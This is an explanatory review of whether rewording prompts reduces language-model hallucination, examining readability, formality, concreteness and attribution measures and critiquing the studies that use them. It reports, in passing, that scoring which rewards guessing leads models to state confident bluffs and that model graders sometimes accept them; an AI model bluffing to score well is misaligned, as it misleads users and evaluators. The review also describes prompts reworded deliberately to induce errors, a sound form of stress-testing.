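# Does rephrasing a prompt reduce language-model hallucination? Definitions, measures and evidence on prompt comprehensibility

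## The claim and the terms it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the text a user gives them is the prompt. The models sometimes produce falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. People often advise users to reduce it by asking more clearly, on the theory that a model understands some wordings better than others and makes up less when it understands.

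Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, illustrate the advice with a pair of prompts to a model they do not name. To "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", the model answered that the Dartmouth, the Eleanor and the Beaver were British-owned merchant vessels operated by British companies. To "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?", it answered that the owners were a partnership of American merchants. It named Francis Rotch, a wealthy figure in New England whaling, as the principal owner, and his brother Joseph and their cousin William as the others. Rawte and colleagues present the first answer as a hallucination and the second as its correction.

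The history mostly supports them. Carp (2013), in *7 Myths about the Boston Tea Party*, counts the "three British ships" as a myth because all three were private property and American colonists owned at least a share of each. The Rotch family of Nantucket owned two of the ships. The Boston merchant John Rowe owned the third, the Eleanor, as the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *The Boston Tea Party* confirms.

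But the corrected answer also has errors. According to the family history in the Boston Tea Party Ships and Museum's *The Dartmouth*, William was Francis's brother, not his cousin. The museum's *Three Ships Used In The Boston Tea Party* names the father, Joseph Rotch, as the owner and the 23-year-old Francis as his representative in Boston. The first answer is a little better than it looks, because colonists in 1773 considered themselves British subjects. "British-owned" is therefore partly a matter of wording, though "British companies" is harder to defend. Even the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Boston Tea Party* repeats the false version, saying that the protestors boarded "three British ships". The rewritten prompt improved the answer but left some errors, and it is more than a paraphrase because it supplies the word "American".

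### How the wording reaches the answer

A model answering from memory does not look anything up. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK" split into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. If *c* stands for the prompt and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

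$$p(w_1 \dots w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The software usually samples from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

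Every factor in that product depends on the prompt, so changing one word can change all of them, and often it should. "She lost it and was completely out of" calls for "her mind", while "He lost it and was completely out of" calls for "his mind". A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same prediction for both prompts. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must err at least half the time on the pair. Modern models use the whole prompt, which removes that problem but also lets differences in wording that shouldn't matter affect the answer. Early tokens also constrain later ones. For example, once an answer has called the ships British, a sentence about British companies is a natural continuation.

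### What counts as a hallucination

In this claim, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations similarly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". If a model declines to answer or says it does not know, that is an abstention, not a hallucination, even if it is useless to the person asking.

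Other authors define hallucination more broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, include output that is unfaithful to its context, meaning a text the user has supplied. Output can be unfaithful but true, as when a summary adds a correct figure that appears nowhere in the document, or faithful but false, as when it copies a wrong figure from the document. A question like the one about the ships comes with no document, so the test is whether the answer is true.

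Mistakes in reasoning are harder to separate from hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and his co-authors call this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the prompt. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. Yet the prompt contains every fact needed to answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. Hu and colleagues give an everyday example, asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions like this, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

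The distinction between miscounts and invented facts is not sharp, since a wrong count stated as fact is also a false statement. It is still worth keeping, because if a study pools miscounts with invented birthdays, its results cannot show whether a new wording helped the model recall a fact or only prompted it to work more carefully.

### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to produce

Rewording the question "Who owned the Dartmouth?" might help a model that learned the owner's name but failed to produce it, but it won't help a model that never learned the name. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish these cases, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

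For each question, they drew eight answers and calculated the share that were correct, counting only answers graded right or wrong. A model *encodes* a fact if that share exceeds one half on at least one of two tasks that recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. Both tasks give the model the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a direct question that follows the text. A model *knows* a fact only if the share exceeds one half on all four ordinary questions about it. Two are phrasings of a question in the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two are phrasings of the reverse question (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

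GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with it, they still failed to recall 11–12%. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

This leaves room for wording to matter in large models, but perhaps less than it seems. The text that drew out the encoded facts was about a hundred words long. It did not contain the answer, but it gave a lot of other information on the subject, so its success does not show that a plain rewording would have worked. In the Tea Party case, neither prompt contains the name Rotch, which suggests that the model had it stored. The model may also have learned the false version from pages like the Historical Society's, in which case its first answer reproduced an error in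 its training text.

### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest method is to have people read the output. Rawte and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to label text sentence by sentence for false persons, locations, numbers and acronyms. Their table gives a total of 36,910 hallucinated sentences, although its four categories add up to 36,400. The labels depend heavily on how the instructions define a hallucination. In the example Rawte and colleagues give for acronyms, a model expanded PDF in "Robert used PDF for his math homework" as Portable Document Format. Most readers would probably do the same, but Rawte and colleagues count it as a hallucination because in mathematics the letters stand for probability density function.

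Human reading is also slow, and Calderon and colleagues had more than four million answers to grade. They used an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. A second judge from another company agreed with the first 98.2% of the time. That is reassuring for short answers with a known solution, but two judges can accept the same wrong answer. Kalai and his co-authors warn that model graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlapping words, are worse. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) faults them for missing factual consistency. For example, swapping "British" for "American" can make an answer false but changes only one word.

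Long answers rarely have a single reference to match, so researchers split them into separate claims, search the web or an encyclopedia for relevant passages, and have a model decide whether a passage *entails* each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. FActScore and LongFact, two of the long-form benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list, are usually scored in roughly this way. If a source is wrong, the method can accept a false claim. For example, a checker that retrieved the Historical Society's page would have accepted the claim about the British ships.

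Researchers usually measure hallucination on short questions with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* classifies responses as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". The "not attempted" category matters a great deal for any claim about reducing hallucination, as SimpleQA results for three OpenAI models show.

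| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5, question as written | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5, abstaining when two answers disagree | 42% | 14% | 44% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI. The newer small model gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini but got slightly fewer questions right. The last two rows are calculated from scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). One of these scores is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so 49% right and a score of 0.05 imply 44% wrong. In the paper's method, GPT-5 answered twice, checked whether the answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. This got no additional questions right, but it withheld answers that were mostly wrong,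 so wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7.

A prompt can have the same effect. In the same experiment, Kalai and his co-authors added a note to each question stating how much credit an abstention would earn. With half credit for abstaining, GPT-5's score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models they tested abstained more as the stated credit increased, though the questions themselves were no clearer. A rewritten prompt may therefore yield fewer false answers because the model gives more right answers or only because it abstains more, and readers can't tell which from a single hallucination rate.

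### The claim as three premises

Stated in full, the advice to write clearer prompts depends on three premises:

1. Different wordings of one question differ in how well a model can comprehend them.
2. Rephrasing can raise a question's comprehensibility.
3. Poor comprehension causes some hallucinations.

To support the first premise, a researcher needs a measure of comprehensibility that does not depend on whether the answer was right. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the wrong answer is used as evidence that the wording was hard to understand, and the wording is then used to explain the wrong answer. The premise also needs wordings that differ on the measure, and one study gives reason for caution. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's text with more natural phrasings of the same questions. They found no significant effect of phrasing in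 104 statistical tests, which covered all 13 models with and without intermediate reasoning. However, they had already excluded every question that had several answers or needed clarification, so they were comparing clear wordings with each other, and an unclear wording might do worse. They also tested overall performance, so rephrasing could have helped on some questions and hurt on others, with the effects cancelling out.

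Testing the second premise requires applying the same measure to a prompt before and after rewriting it. The rewrite must keep the meaning and the correct answer the same, because otherwise the rewritten prompt may be an easier question.

The third claim is causal and the hardest to establish. Lamba and colleagues list prompt sensitivity and contextual ambiguity among the things that shape a model's output when it answers, but listing them does not show how large their effects are. A correlation between awkward prompts and false answers would not be enough either, because obscure subjects may attract awkward questions, and models do worse on those subjects anyway. Of the facts it had encoded, Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of those from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. To establish the claim, an experiment would have to change a prompt's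 comprehensibility while keeping its information, length and word familiarity constant, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Even if the experiment succeeded, many hallucinations would remain. Kalai and his co-authors derive a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates about arbitrary facts after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The limit is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing scores better. These causes of hallucination don't depend on unclear questions. The birthday prompt that drew three false dates from DeepSeek-V3 was clearly worded and told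 the model to answer only if it knew.

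## Readability, formality and concreteness as measures of a clear prompt

The first researchers to test whether clearer prompts reduce hallucination used readability, formality and concreteness, three scores designed with human readers in mind. A program can calculate all three from the prompt alone.

### How the three scores work

The oldest is the Reading Ease score, which Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced. It falls as sentences and words get longer:

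$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* sets a score of 60 as the minimum for plain English. In his samples, comics averaged 92, Sports Illustrated 63 and the Wall Street Journal 43.

"Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" has nine words and eleven syllables, so its score is

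$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 9 - 84.6 \times \frac{11}{9} \approx 94.$$

"Which individuals possessed the ships that were part of the Boston Tea Party?" asks much the same thing in 13 words and 20 syllables:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 13 - 84.6 \times \frac{20}{13} \approx 63.$$

The question has gone from easier to read than a comic to about as hard as Sports Illustrated. The whole drop in score comes from replacing "who owned" with "which individuals possessed". The extra clause doesn't lower the score, because "Who owned the ships that were part of the Boston Tea Party?" includes it and scores 96. In a text this short, two or three words can determine the score.

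The formality score comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*. By "deep" formality they mean wording that avoids ambiguity by depending as little as possible on context. "She put it there" makes sense only to someone who knows who, what and where, while a sentence full of names and descriptions can stand alone. Their formula estimates this from parts of speech, each as a percentage of the words:

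$$F = \frac{\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100}{2}$$

In "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", seven of the nine words raise the score and two ("who" and "owned") lower it, giving about 78. "Which individuals possessed the ships…" scores about 69 because it has an extra verb and an extra pronoun. Most English speakers would call the second question more formal, so the formula ranks them in the wrong order. *Formality Score*, the manual page for a program that computes the measure, quotes Heylighen and Dewaele's warning that a sample probably needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable. They recommended using the score for single sentences only as an illustration. Most prompts are far shorter than a few hundred words.

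Concreteness is a property of single words. Marc Brysbaert, Amy Beth Warriner and Victor Kuperman published ratings in 2014 for 37,058 English words and 2,896 two-word expressions, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). "Apple" and "chair" are concrete because people can see and touch the things they name, while "justice" and "wisdom" are abstract. A sentence's score is the average of its words' ratings.

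Concreteness differs from specificity, which is how precisely a question defines what is being asked. "The dog sat on the chair by the water" is full of concrete words, but the reader can't tell which dog, chair or water is meant. None of the three scores depends on word order, so shuffling a prompt into nonsense wouldn't change its readability or concreteness, and wouldn't change its formality as long as each word kept its part of speech.

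### Two studies of New York Times tweets

In 2023, Rawte and colleagues published the first study of how these scores relate to hallucination. They gave 2,500 New York Times tweets to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and used the sentence labels from Mechanical Turk workers to compare prompts with low, middle and high scores. More formal prompts were associated with fewer hallucinations, especially about people and places. More concrete prompts were also associated with fewer, especially about numbers and acronyms. The results for readability were mixed. Easy-to-read prompts tended to have fewer hallucinations, but so did some difficult prompts that were also formal.

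The Boston Tea Party example fits the finding on formality but not the idea that more readable prompts are less likely to cause hallucination. The question that got the wrong answer scores 94 for readability, while the one that got the better answer, "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?", scores only 61. The second question is more formal, at about 83 against 78, but it also names a ship and a nationality.

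In the follow-up, *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2024) present the easier question as the better prompt, whereas the first paper presents it as the worse one. They start with a clumsy question about "which individuals possessed" the ships, then use a method based on attribution scores to choose a paraphrase that begins "Who were the owners". They report that readability rises from 29 to 58. A hand count gives 37 and 68; their software seems to have counted punctuation marks as words.

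The follow-up extended the study to 21 models and changed the cut-offs between low, middle and high. The new cut-offs are about one standard deviation either side of a midpoint, presumably the tweets' average score.

| Score | Middle band in 2023 | Middle band in 2024 | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 31–70 | 13.7–52.4 | 33 |
| Formality | 31–70 | 45.7–70 | 58 |
| Concreteness | 2.5–3.5 | 3.03–3.47 | 3.25 |

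The new bands are more sensible than round numbers, but they cast doubt on the first study. Both papers used 2,500 tweets from the same newspaper, so the spread of scores was probably similar. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 60 of the 2,500 tweets would have counted as highly readable in 2023 and fewer than 30 as low in formality. The low-concreteness group would have contained about one tweet, which is too few for a meaningful comparison between "abstract" and "concrete" prompts.

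The 2024 paper also claims that concreteness scores between 2.2 and 3.3 work best for preventing hallucinations and that models do not process prompts above 3.3 well. The lower limit is nearly five standard deviations below the average, where there can be almost no data. The upper limit is barely above the average, so roughly two in five tweets would exceed it. The range also does not match the paper's own bands, since it includes most of the low group and part of the middle one.

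The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Alongside it, Rawte and colleagues write that raising a prompt's concreteness can help to prevent hallucinations about people and places, although by their own account raising it past 3.3 should do harm. In the Boston example, the paraphrase they choose is less concrete than the original (2.97 against 3.27). They also mark as correct a second paraphrase, "Who owned which ships were associated with the Boston Tea Party?", which has a concreteness of 3.51. That question is ungrammatical, yet it has the highest formality and concreteness of the three versions for which they print scores.

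Concreteness seemed to help with numbers and acronyms in the 2023 paper, but with people and places in the 2024 paper. The count of sentences with invented people also fell from 14,850 to 9,570, even though the number of models rose from 15 to 21. A drop that large suggests that the labelling changed or that the category is hard to apply consistently.

The printed formality scores also have a problem. The 2024 paper gives 54.5 for "The big thing in the corner dates from the 18th century." Ten of the sentence's eleven words raise formality and one lowers it, so the formula gives about 91. The printed figure results from using raw counts instead of percentages: (10 − 1 + 100) / 2 = 54.5. With raw counts, a 20-word sentence can only score between 40 and 60. The tweets' scores have a standard deviation of 12.1, which is too wide for short texts scored that way, so the mistake may affect only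 the examples.

### What else differs between the tweets

Even with perfectly accurate scores, comparing different tweets can't show that wording caused a difference in hallucination. A tweet about central banking will probably have longer words than one about a football match, and a model may also know less about the banking story, so readability can vary with how well the model knows the topic.

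Some of the tweets are about events that happened after several of the models were trained. One example in the 2024 paper is about the shooting at Michigan State University in February 2023. The tweet says the three people killed were students, and a model continued it with three invented names and ages. GPT-2 could not have supplied the right names however the tweet was worded, because OpenAI released it in 2019.

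The tweets are statements for a model to continue, whereas the usual advice about clear prompts concerns questions and instructions. A statement doesn't specify what the model should add. One model might write a cautious, general paragraph, while another might list names of victims, dates and places that nobody requested, giving the labellers many more chances to find an error. A prompt style that leads to vaguer continuations would then look safer, even if it was no more comprehensible to the model.

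Heylighen and Dewaele define a text as more formal when it spells out context that a reader would otherwise have to guess, usually by adding names, places and descriptions. A formal tweet therefore tends to give the model more facts and leave it fewer to invent. If formal tweets lead to fewer hallucinations, the extra information may be the reason. Making a prompt more formal in this sense would be an enriching rewrite rather than a paraphrase.

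The 2024 paper also lists as a limitation that the three properties are "NOT independent". Nouns and adjectives tend to be longer than pronouns and common verbs, so raising formality will often lower readability. Analyzing one score at a time therefore can't show which of them matters. A regression that included all three scores, along with the topic and the age of each event, could have helped separate their effects, but neither paper contains one.

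Both papers present their main results as bar charts without significance tests. The first study reports 180 rates for each score (15 models × four kinds of hallucination × three levels). Some of these rates will rise or fall steadily across the three levels by chance, especially where a group contains only a few tweets.

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided two of these problems by using questions instead of tweets and human ratings instead of formulas. People rated each question's readability, formality and concreteness from 1 to 5, in five domains including biomedicine and finance. ChatGPT hallucinated less on questions with higher ratings for all three. This supports the association, though few or no questions received some of the ratings, and the study still compared different questions rather than rewordings of the same one.

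But in the same paper, when ChatGPT refined the questions before answering them, the share of its answers with at least one hallucination rose from 59.8% to 64.4% in the open domain and by one or two percentage points in biomedicine and science. It fell from 46.8% to 44.2% in finance and hardly changed in education. If good wording caused the association, refining the questions should have helped more. Li and colleagues give no ratings for the refined questions, so the rewrites may not have improved the wording. But the simpler explanation is that well-written questions in their data were also easier to answer for other reasons.

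### Whether measures for human readers suit models

Formulas like Flesch's predict reading ease poorly even for people. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared readability scores with eye-tracking measures of how easily adults read English texts. Traditional formulas, commercial systems and leading language models all predicted reading ease poorly compared with simple word properties that psychologists use. This held for both native speakers and second-language readers.

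Syllable count has even less to do with difficulty for a language model. A model receives text as tokens, and a common long word such as "individuals" may be a single token. Long words are often rare, and rarity might matter to a model, but then it would be better to measure rarity directly.

The formula also misses a kind of difficulty that affects both people and models. Most people stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", an example linguists often use, which means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. The sentence has seven words of one syllable each, so its Flesch score is 115, beyond the easy end of the scale.

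*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested comprehension more directly by asking people and models the same questions about structurally difficult sentences. The models did better than the people overall but still struggled. Letting a model reason before answering helped only if the model was already strong. So sentence structure can make a text harder for models to understand. A regression in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) also links complex clauses to a slightly higher risk of hallucination, but neither result supports using syllable counts to measure readability.

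Readability made almost no difference to accuracy when *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini 1,560 practice questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst exams. For each model, the median Flesch score was nearly the same for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. There were plenty of errors to compare, since GPT-4o got about 60% of the Level 2 questions right and o1 about 89%.

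The paper concludes that simpler wording is unlikely to improve performance. That goes further than the evidence, because each question appeared in only one wording. Plainly written questions might test harder finance, which would hide any benefit of plain writing. Professionals also edited these questions, and most scored between 30 and 60, so the result is weak evidence about confused prompts typed in a hurry. The exam is also multiple choice, so it measures wrong choices, not the invented details that the tweet studies looked for.

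### Changing the style of the same question

Comparing answers to different wordings of the same question keeps the topic constant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusionist's Prompt* with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They had a model reword questions to try to lower one score at a time (readability, formality or concreteness), and people checked whether GPT-4o's answers were true.

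| Score that the rewording targeted | Score before | Score after | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 89.1 | 55.8 | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Formality | 51.2 | 50.5 | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Concreteness | 2.95 | 2.44 | 91.7% | 66.7% |

The percentages are all exact twelfths, so the graders may have read as few as 12 answers in each condition. If they did, accuracy fell by two, one and three answers. That would weaken this evidence, which otherwise seems much better than the tweets because the questions were meant to stay the same and accuracy fell every time.

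The formality result is also odd, because accuracy fell by about eight percentage points while the score hardly moved. Formality as the formula measures it is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, unless Wang and colleagues also used raw counts, which would make a real change look tiny. Either way, the rewording must have changed other features of the questions that could have lowered accuracy.

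A larger test in the same paper combined all the changes. An LLM judge scored the factual errors in each answer from 0 to 10, and the average score rose by between 1.3 and 2.2 points for each of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Wording can clearly make answers worse, but Wang and colleagues designed this rewording to cause errors. The new questions scored 0.66 for similarity to the originals, on a measure where identical questions score 1 and random pairs 0.07, so some may have a different correct answer. Even if none do, making a clear question less clear is a different intervention from improving an ordinary one, and a question that already scores 89 for readability has little room to get easier.

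More recently, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) tested ordinary differences in style on ChatInvent, an assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca that carries out requests by running chemistry software. The researchers wrote 20 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce four versions of each, from very formal to very informal, for a total of 100. They checked and adjusted Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements against those of five human experts, then had it judge the answers to 70 of the questions.

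Granqvist and colleagues found no strong evidence that formality mattered once they excluded nine runs that had failed for reasons unrelated to style. Five of these runs had reached a limit on the number of steps, and the model provider's content filter had refused the other four. Four of the five that ran out of steps were versions of a single question. In the remaining runs, relevance and clarity were at their maximum for every style, and completeness varied between 0.67 and 0.77 with no steady trend. With the failures included, the most formal versions had seemed to do worst on every measure, the reverse of what the tweet studies would predict.

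With only 9 to 15 questions at each level, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also filled in the names of molecules at random for each version, so a formal and an informal version could concern different compounds. The judge scored answers for completeness and relevance, but a complete and relevant answer can still contain a false statement.

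## Comprehension read from inside the model

Readability, formality and concreteness depend only on the text of a prompt, so they are the same for every model. If some models understand a wording better than others, a measure of comprehension has to take the model into account. Researchers have done this by tracing how much each word influences the output, calculating how predictable the prompt is to the model, and querying the model directly.

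### Integrated gradients

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates its output from those numbers. An attribution score estimates how much one part of the input contributed to the output. The obvious way to get such a score is to use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* why the gradient alone is not enough to measure an input's contribution to the output. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero because the output is flat there, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

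Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information. For text, the baseline is usually a set of embeddings made up entirely of zeros. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the output, *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline and α is the fraction of the line covered so far. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

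The scores always add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. For a language model, the output could be the probability of a particular next token. If the model gives "Rotch" a probability of 0.6 after a question and almost 0 after the baseline, the scores of the question's words add up to about 0.6. A word that scores 0.2 accounts for a third of that total, and a word that makes "Rotch" less likely has a negative score.

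Integrated gradients measures a word's influence on the output, and a word can have influence without the model understanding it. Sundararajan and his colleagues trained a small model to predict what type of answer a question needs. "How many" pushed the model towards predicting a number, as it should, but the name "charles" pushed it towards predicting yes or no. Low scores can also mislead. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes all of it to the 1 and none to the 3, although the output depends on comparing them. They acknowledge that the method does not explain interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Yet much of a sentence's meaning comes from interactions between words, as in "Who didn't own the ships?", where the effect of "didn't" depends on "own".

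The scores also depend on which output the researcher chooses to explain. If a model falsely answers that British companies owned the ships, the scores show which words led to that answer, and their total is larger when the model is more confident in it.

### How "Sorry, Come Again?" chooses a paraphrase

In their 2024 paper, Rawte and colleagues adopt the "working hypothesis" that attribution scores show which words a model has comprehended. They consider a prompt well understood if all its words score above a threshold and the model has also read its topic words well. Their method for finding such a prompt has six steps:

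1. GPT-3 writes up to five paraphrases. A filter removes any that are within two word edits of the original or that another model does not judge to follow from it.
2. A program scores every word in each version with integrated gradients and two variants of it, then averages the three scores. One variant follows a path that stays close to the embeddings of real words, and the other changes one word at a time.
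3. The program lists every word that appears in any version. Each version becomes a row of scores, with a 0 for each word it doesn't contain. The average of the rows is the "mean prompt".
4. The program calculates the cosine similarity between each row and the mean prompt. This is 1 if the two have the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.
5. A statistical method called topic modelling finds three groups of five words that tend to occur together in the versions. The program weights the attribution scores by these topics and repeats the comparison.
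6. The program averages the two similarities, with equal weights, and selects the version with the highest result.

In their worked example, the original question about "which individuals possessed" the ships scores 0.64, and the winning paraphrase, which begins "Who were the owners", scores 0.76. The printed results of steps 4 and 5 are identical to four decimal places, so the numbers are probably illustrative.

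Rawte and colleagues select the version closest to the mean prompt. Their text describes this as "minimizing distance to the mean prompt", but their algorithm selects the highest score. The two descriptions are consistent because the quantity they call distance is cosine similarity, which is higher when two rows are closer.

But a prompt can be close to the mean without being well understood. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores, so halving every score in a prompt wouldn't change the result. It therefore can't show whether the words score high enough, and the algorithm doesn't include a threshold.

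Because missing words count as 0, a version can also rank well just by sharing words with the others. If every word that appears in a version of the Boston question gets a score of 1, which requires no model, step 4 still ranks "Who were the owners…" first, with a similarity of 0.92. The ungrammatical "Who owned which ships…" comes second with 0.91, and the original gets 0.87. Counting shared words is enough to pick the same winner in this example, though real attribution scores may change the ranking for other prompts.

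There is also evidence against the idea that every word should score highly. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) applied integrated gradients to factual questions. The scores tended to concentrate on the words that mattered for the answer, such as "town" and "island" in one example, when the model answered correctly, but were spread across the whole question when it hallucinated. A prompt in which every word had a high score would look more like the hallucinated case.

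Other studies also link hallucination to how a model uses its input. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) measured attention, which controls how much a model draws on one token while processing another. Models were generally correct more often when they attended more to the words limiting the answer. *TPA* (2025) found that a model answering from retrieved documents is more likely to hallucinate if the documents contribute little to the nouns in its answer. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that when a translation model hallucinated, the contributions of the source words hardly changed from one output word to the next.

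So attribution can help detect hallucinations, but that doesn't show it can help choose a wording that prevents them. Scattered attribution scores may only mean that the model never learned the fact, which a paraphrase can't fix.

The method also can't be applied directly to every model in the study. Calculating a gradient requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The 21 models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released, yet Rawte and colleagues report averages for all 21. They could have used an open model as a substitute, but they don't describe doing so, and a substitute would be hard to reconcile with their argument that different models need different paraphrases.

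### Pause tokens and the reported results

Rawte and colleagues combine the paraphrases with pause tokens, which have no meaning but give a model extra computation before it answers. They insert the tokens after conjunctions, on the theory that models neglect the middle of long prompts. Each pause is two, five or ten tokens long, and is longer when the preceding text has a lower score on a measure they call "abstractness". The measure combines the text's formality and concreteness and divides by the number of words. Despite its name, the score rises when the words are more concrete.

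They also fine-tune the models (train them further) to use the pauses. The version that worked best, which they call reverse proxy-tuning, trains the last layer of a small model and then uses that model to train the last layer of a larger one. A diagram lists SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, as the small model's training data, but according to the text, all the fine-tuning used CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions.

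To check the answers, they search Google with the prompt and select the 20 sentences most similar to the prompt from the top 20 results. An entailment model then compares each sentence of the answer with those 20 sentences and scores it for support, refutation and neutrality. The table gives the average support and refutation scores.

| Kind of claim | Support: original | Support: paraphrase | Support: paraphrase, pauses and tuning | Refutation: original | Refutation: paraphrase | Refutation: paraphrase, pauses and tuning |
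|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Time | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Comparing the original prompt with the paraphrase comes closest to isolating the effect of rephrasing, because neither condition includes pauses or fine-tuning. On average, the paraphrase accounts for 28% of the total rise in support and 64% of the total fall in refutation. For people, it barely changed support but halved refutation. Measuring support alone would therefore understate the paraphrase's apparent effect.

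Even this comparison doesn't test the comprehension score, because it doesn't compare the selected paraphrase with a random one or the lowest-scoring one. Any rewording by GPT-3 might have worked equally well. The larger gains with pauses are also hard to interpret, because no condition used fine-tuning without pauses. The extra training on questions and answers could have improved the results by itself.

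The entailment scores for support, refutation and neutrality add up to 1.95 in the people category with the original prompt, so they can't be shares of the same sentences. The total falls to 1.50 with the paraphrase, which might exaggerate the drop in refutation. The results still improve in all four categories when each score is divided by its total, so the change in totals probably doesn't explain the whole result. But if the researchers searched Google with the reworded prompt, the evidence used to check the answers changed along with the answers. They also don't report how often models abstained or how many claims they made.

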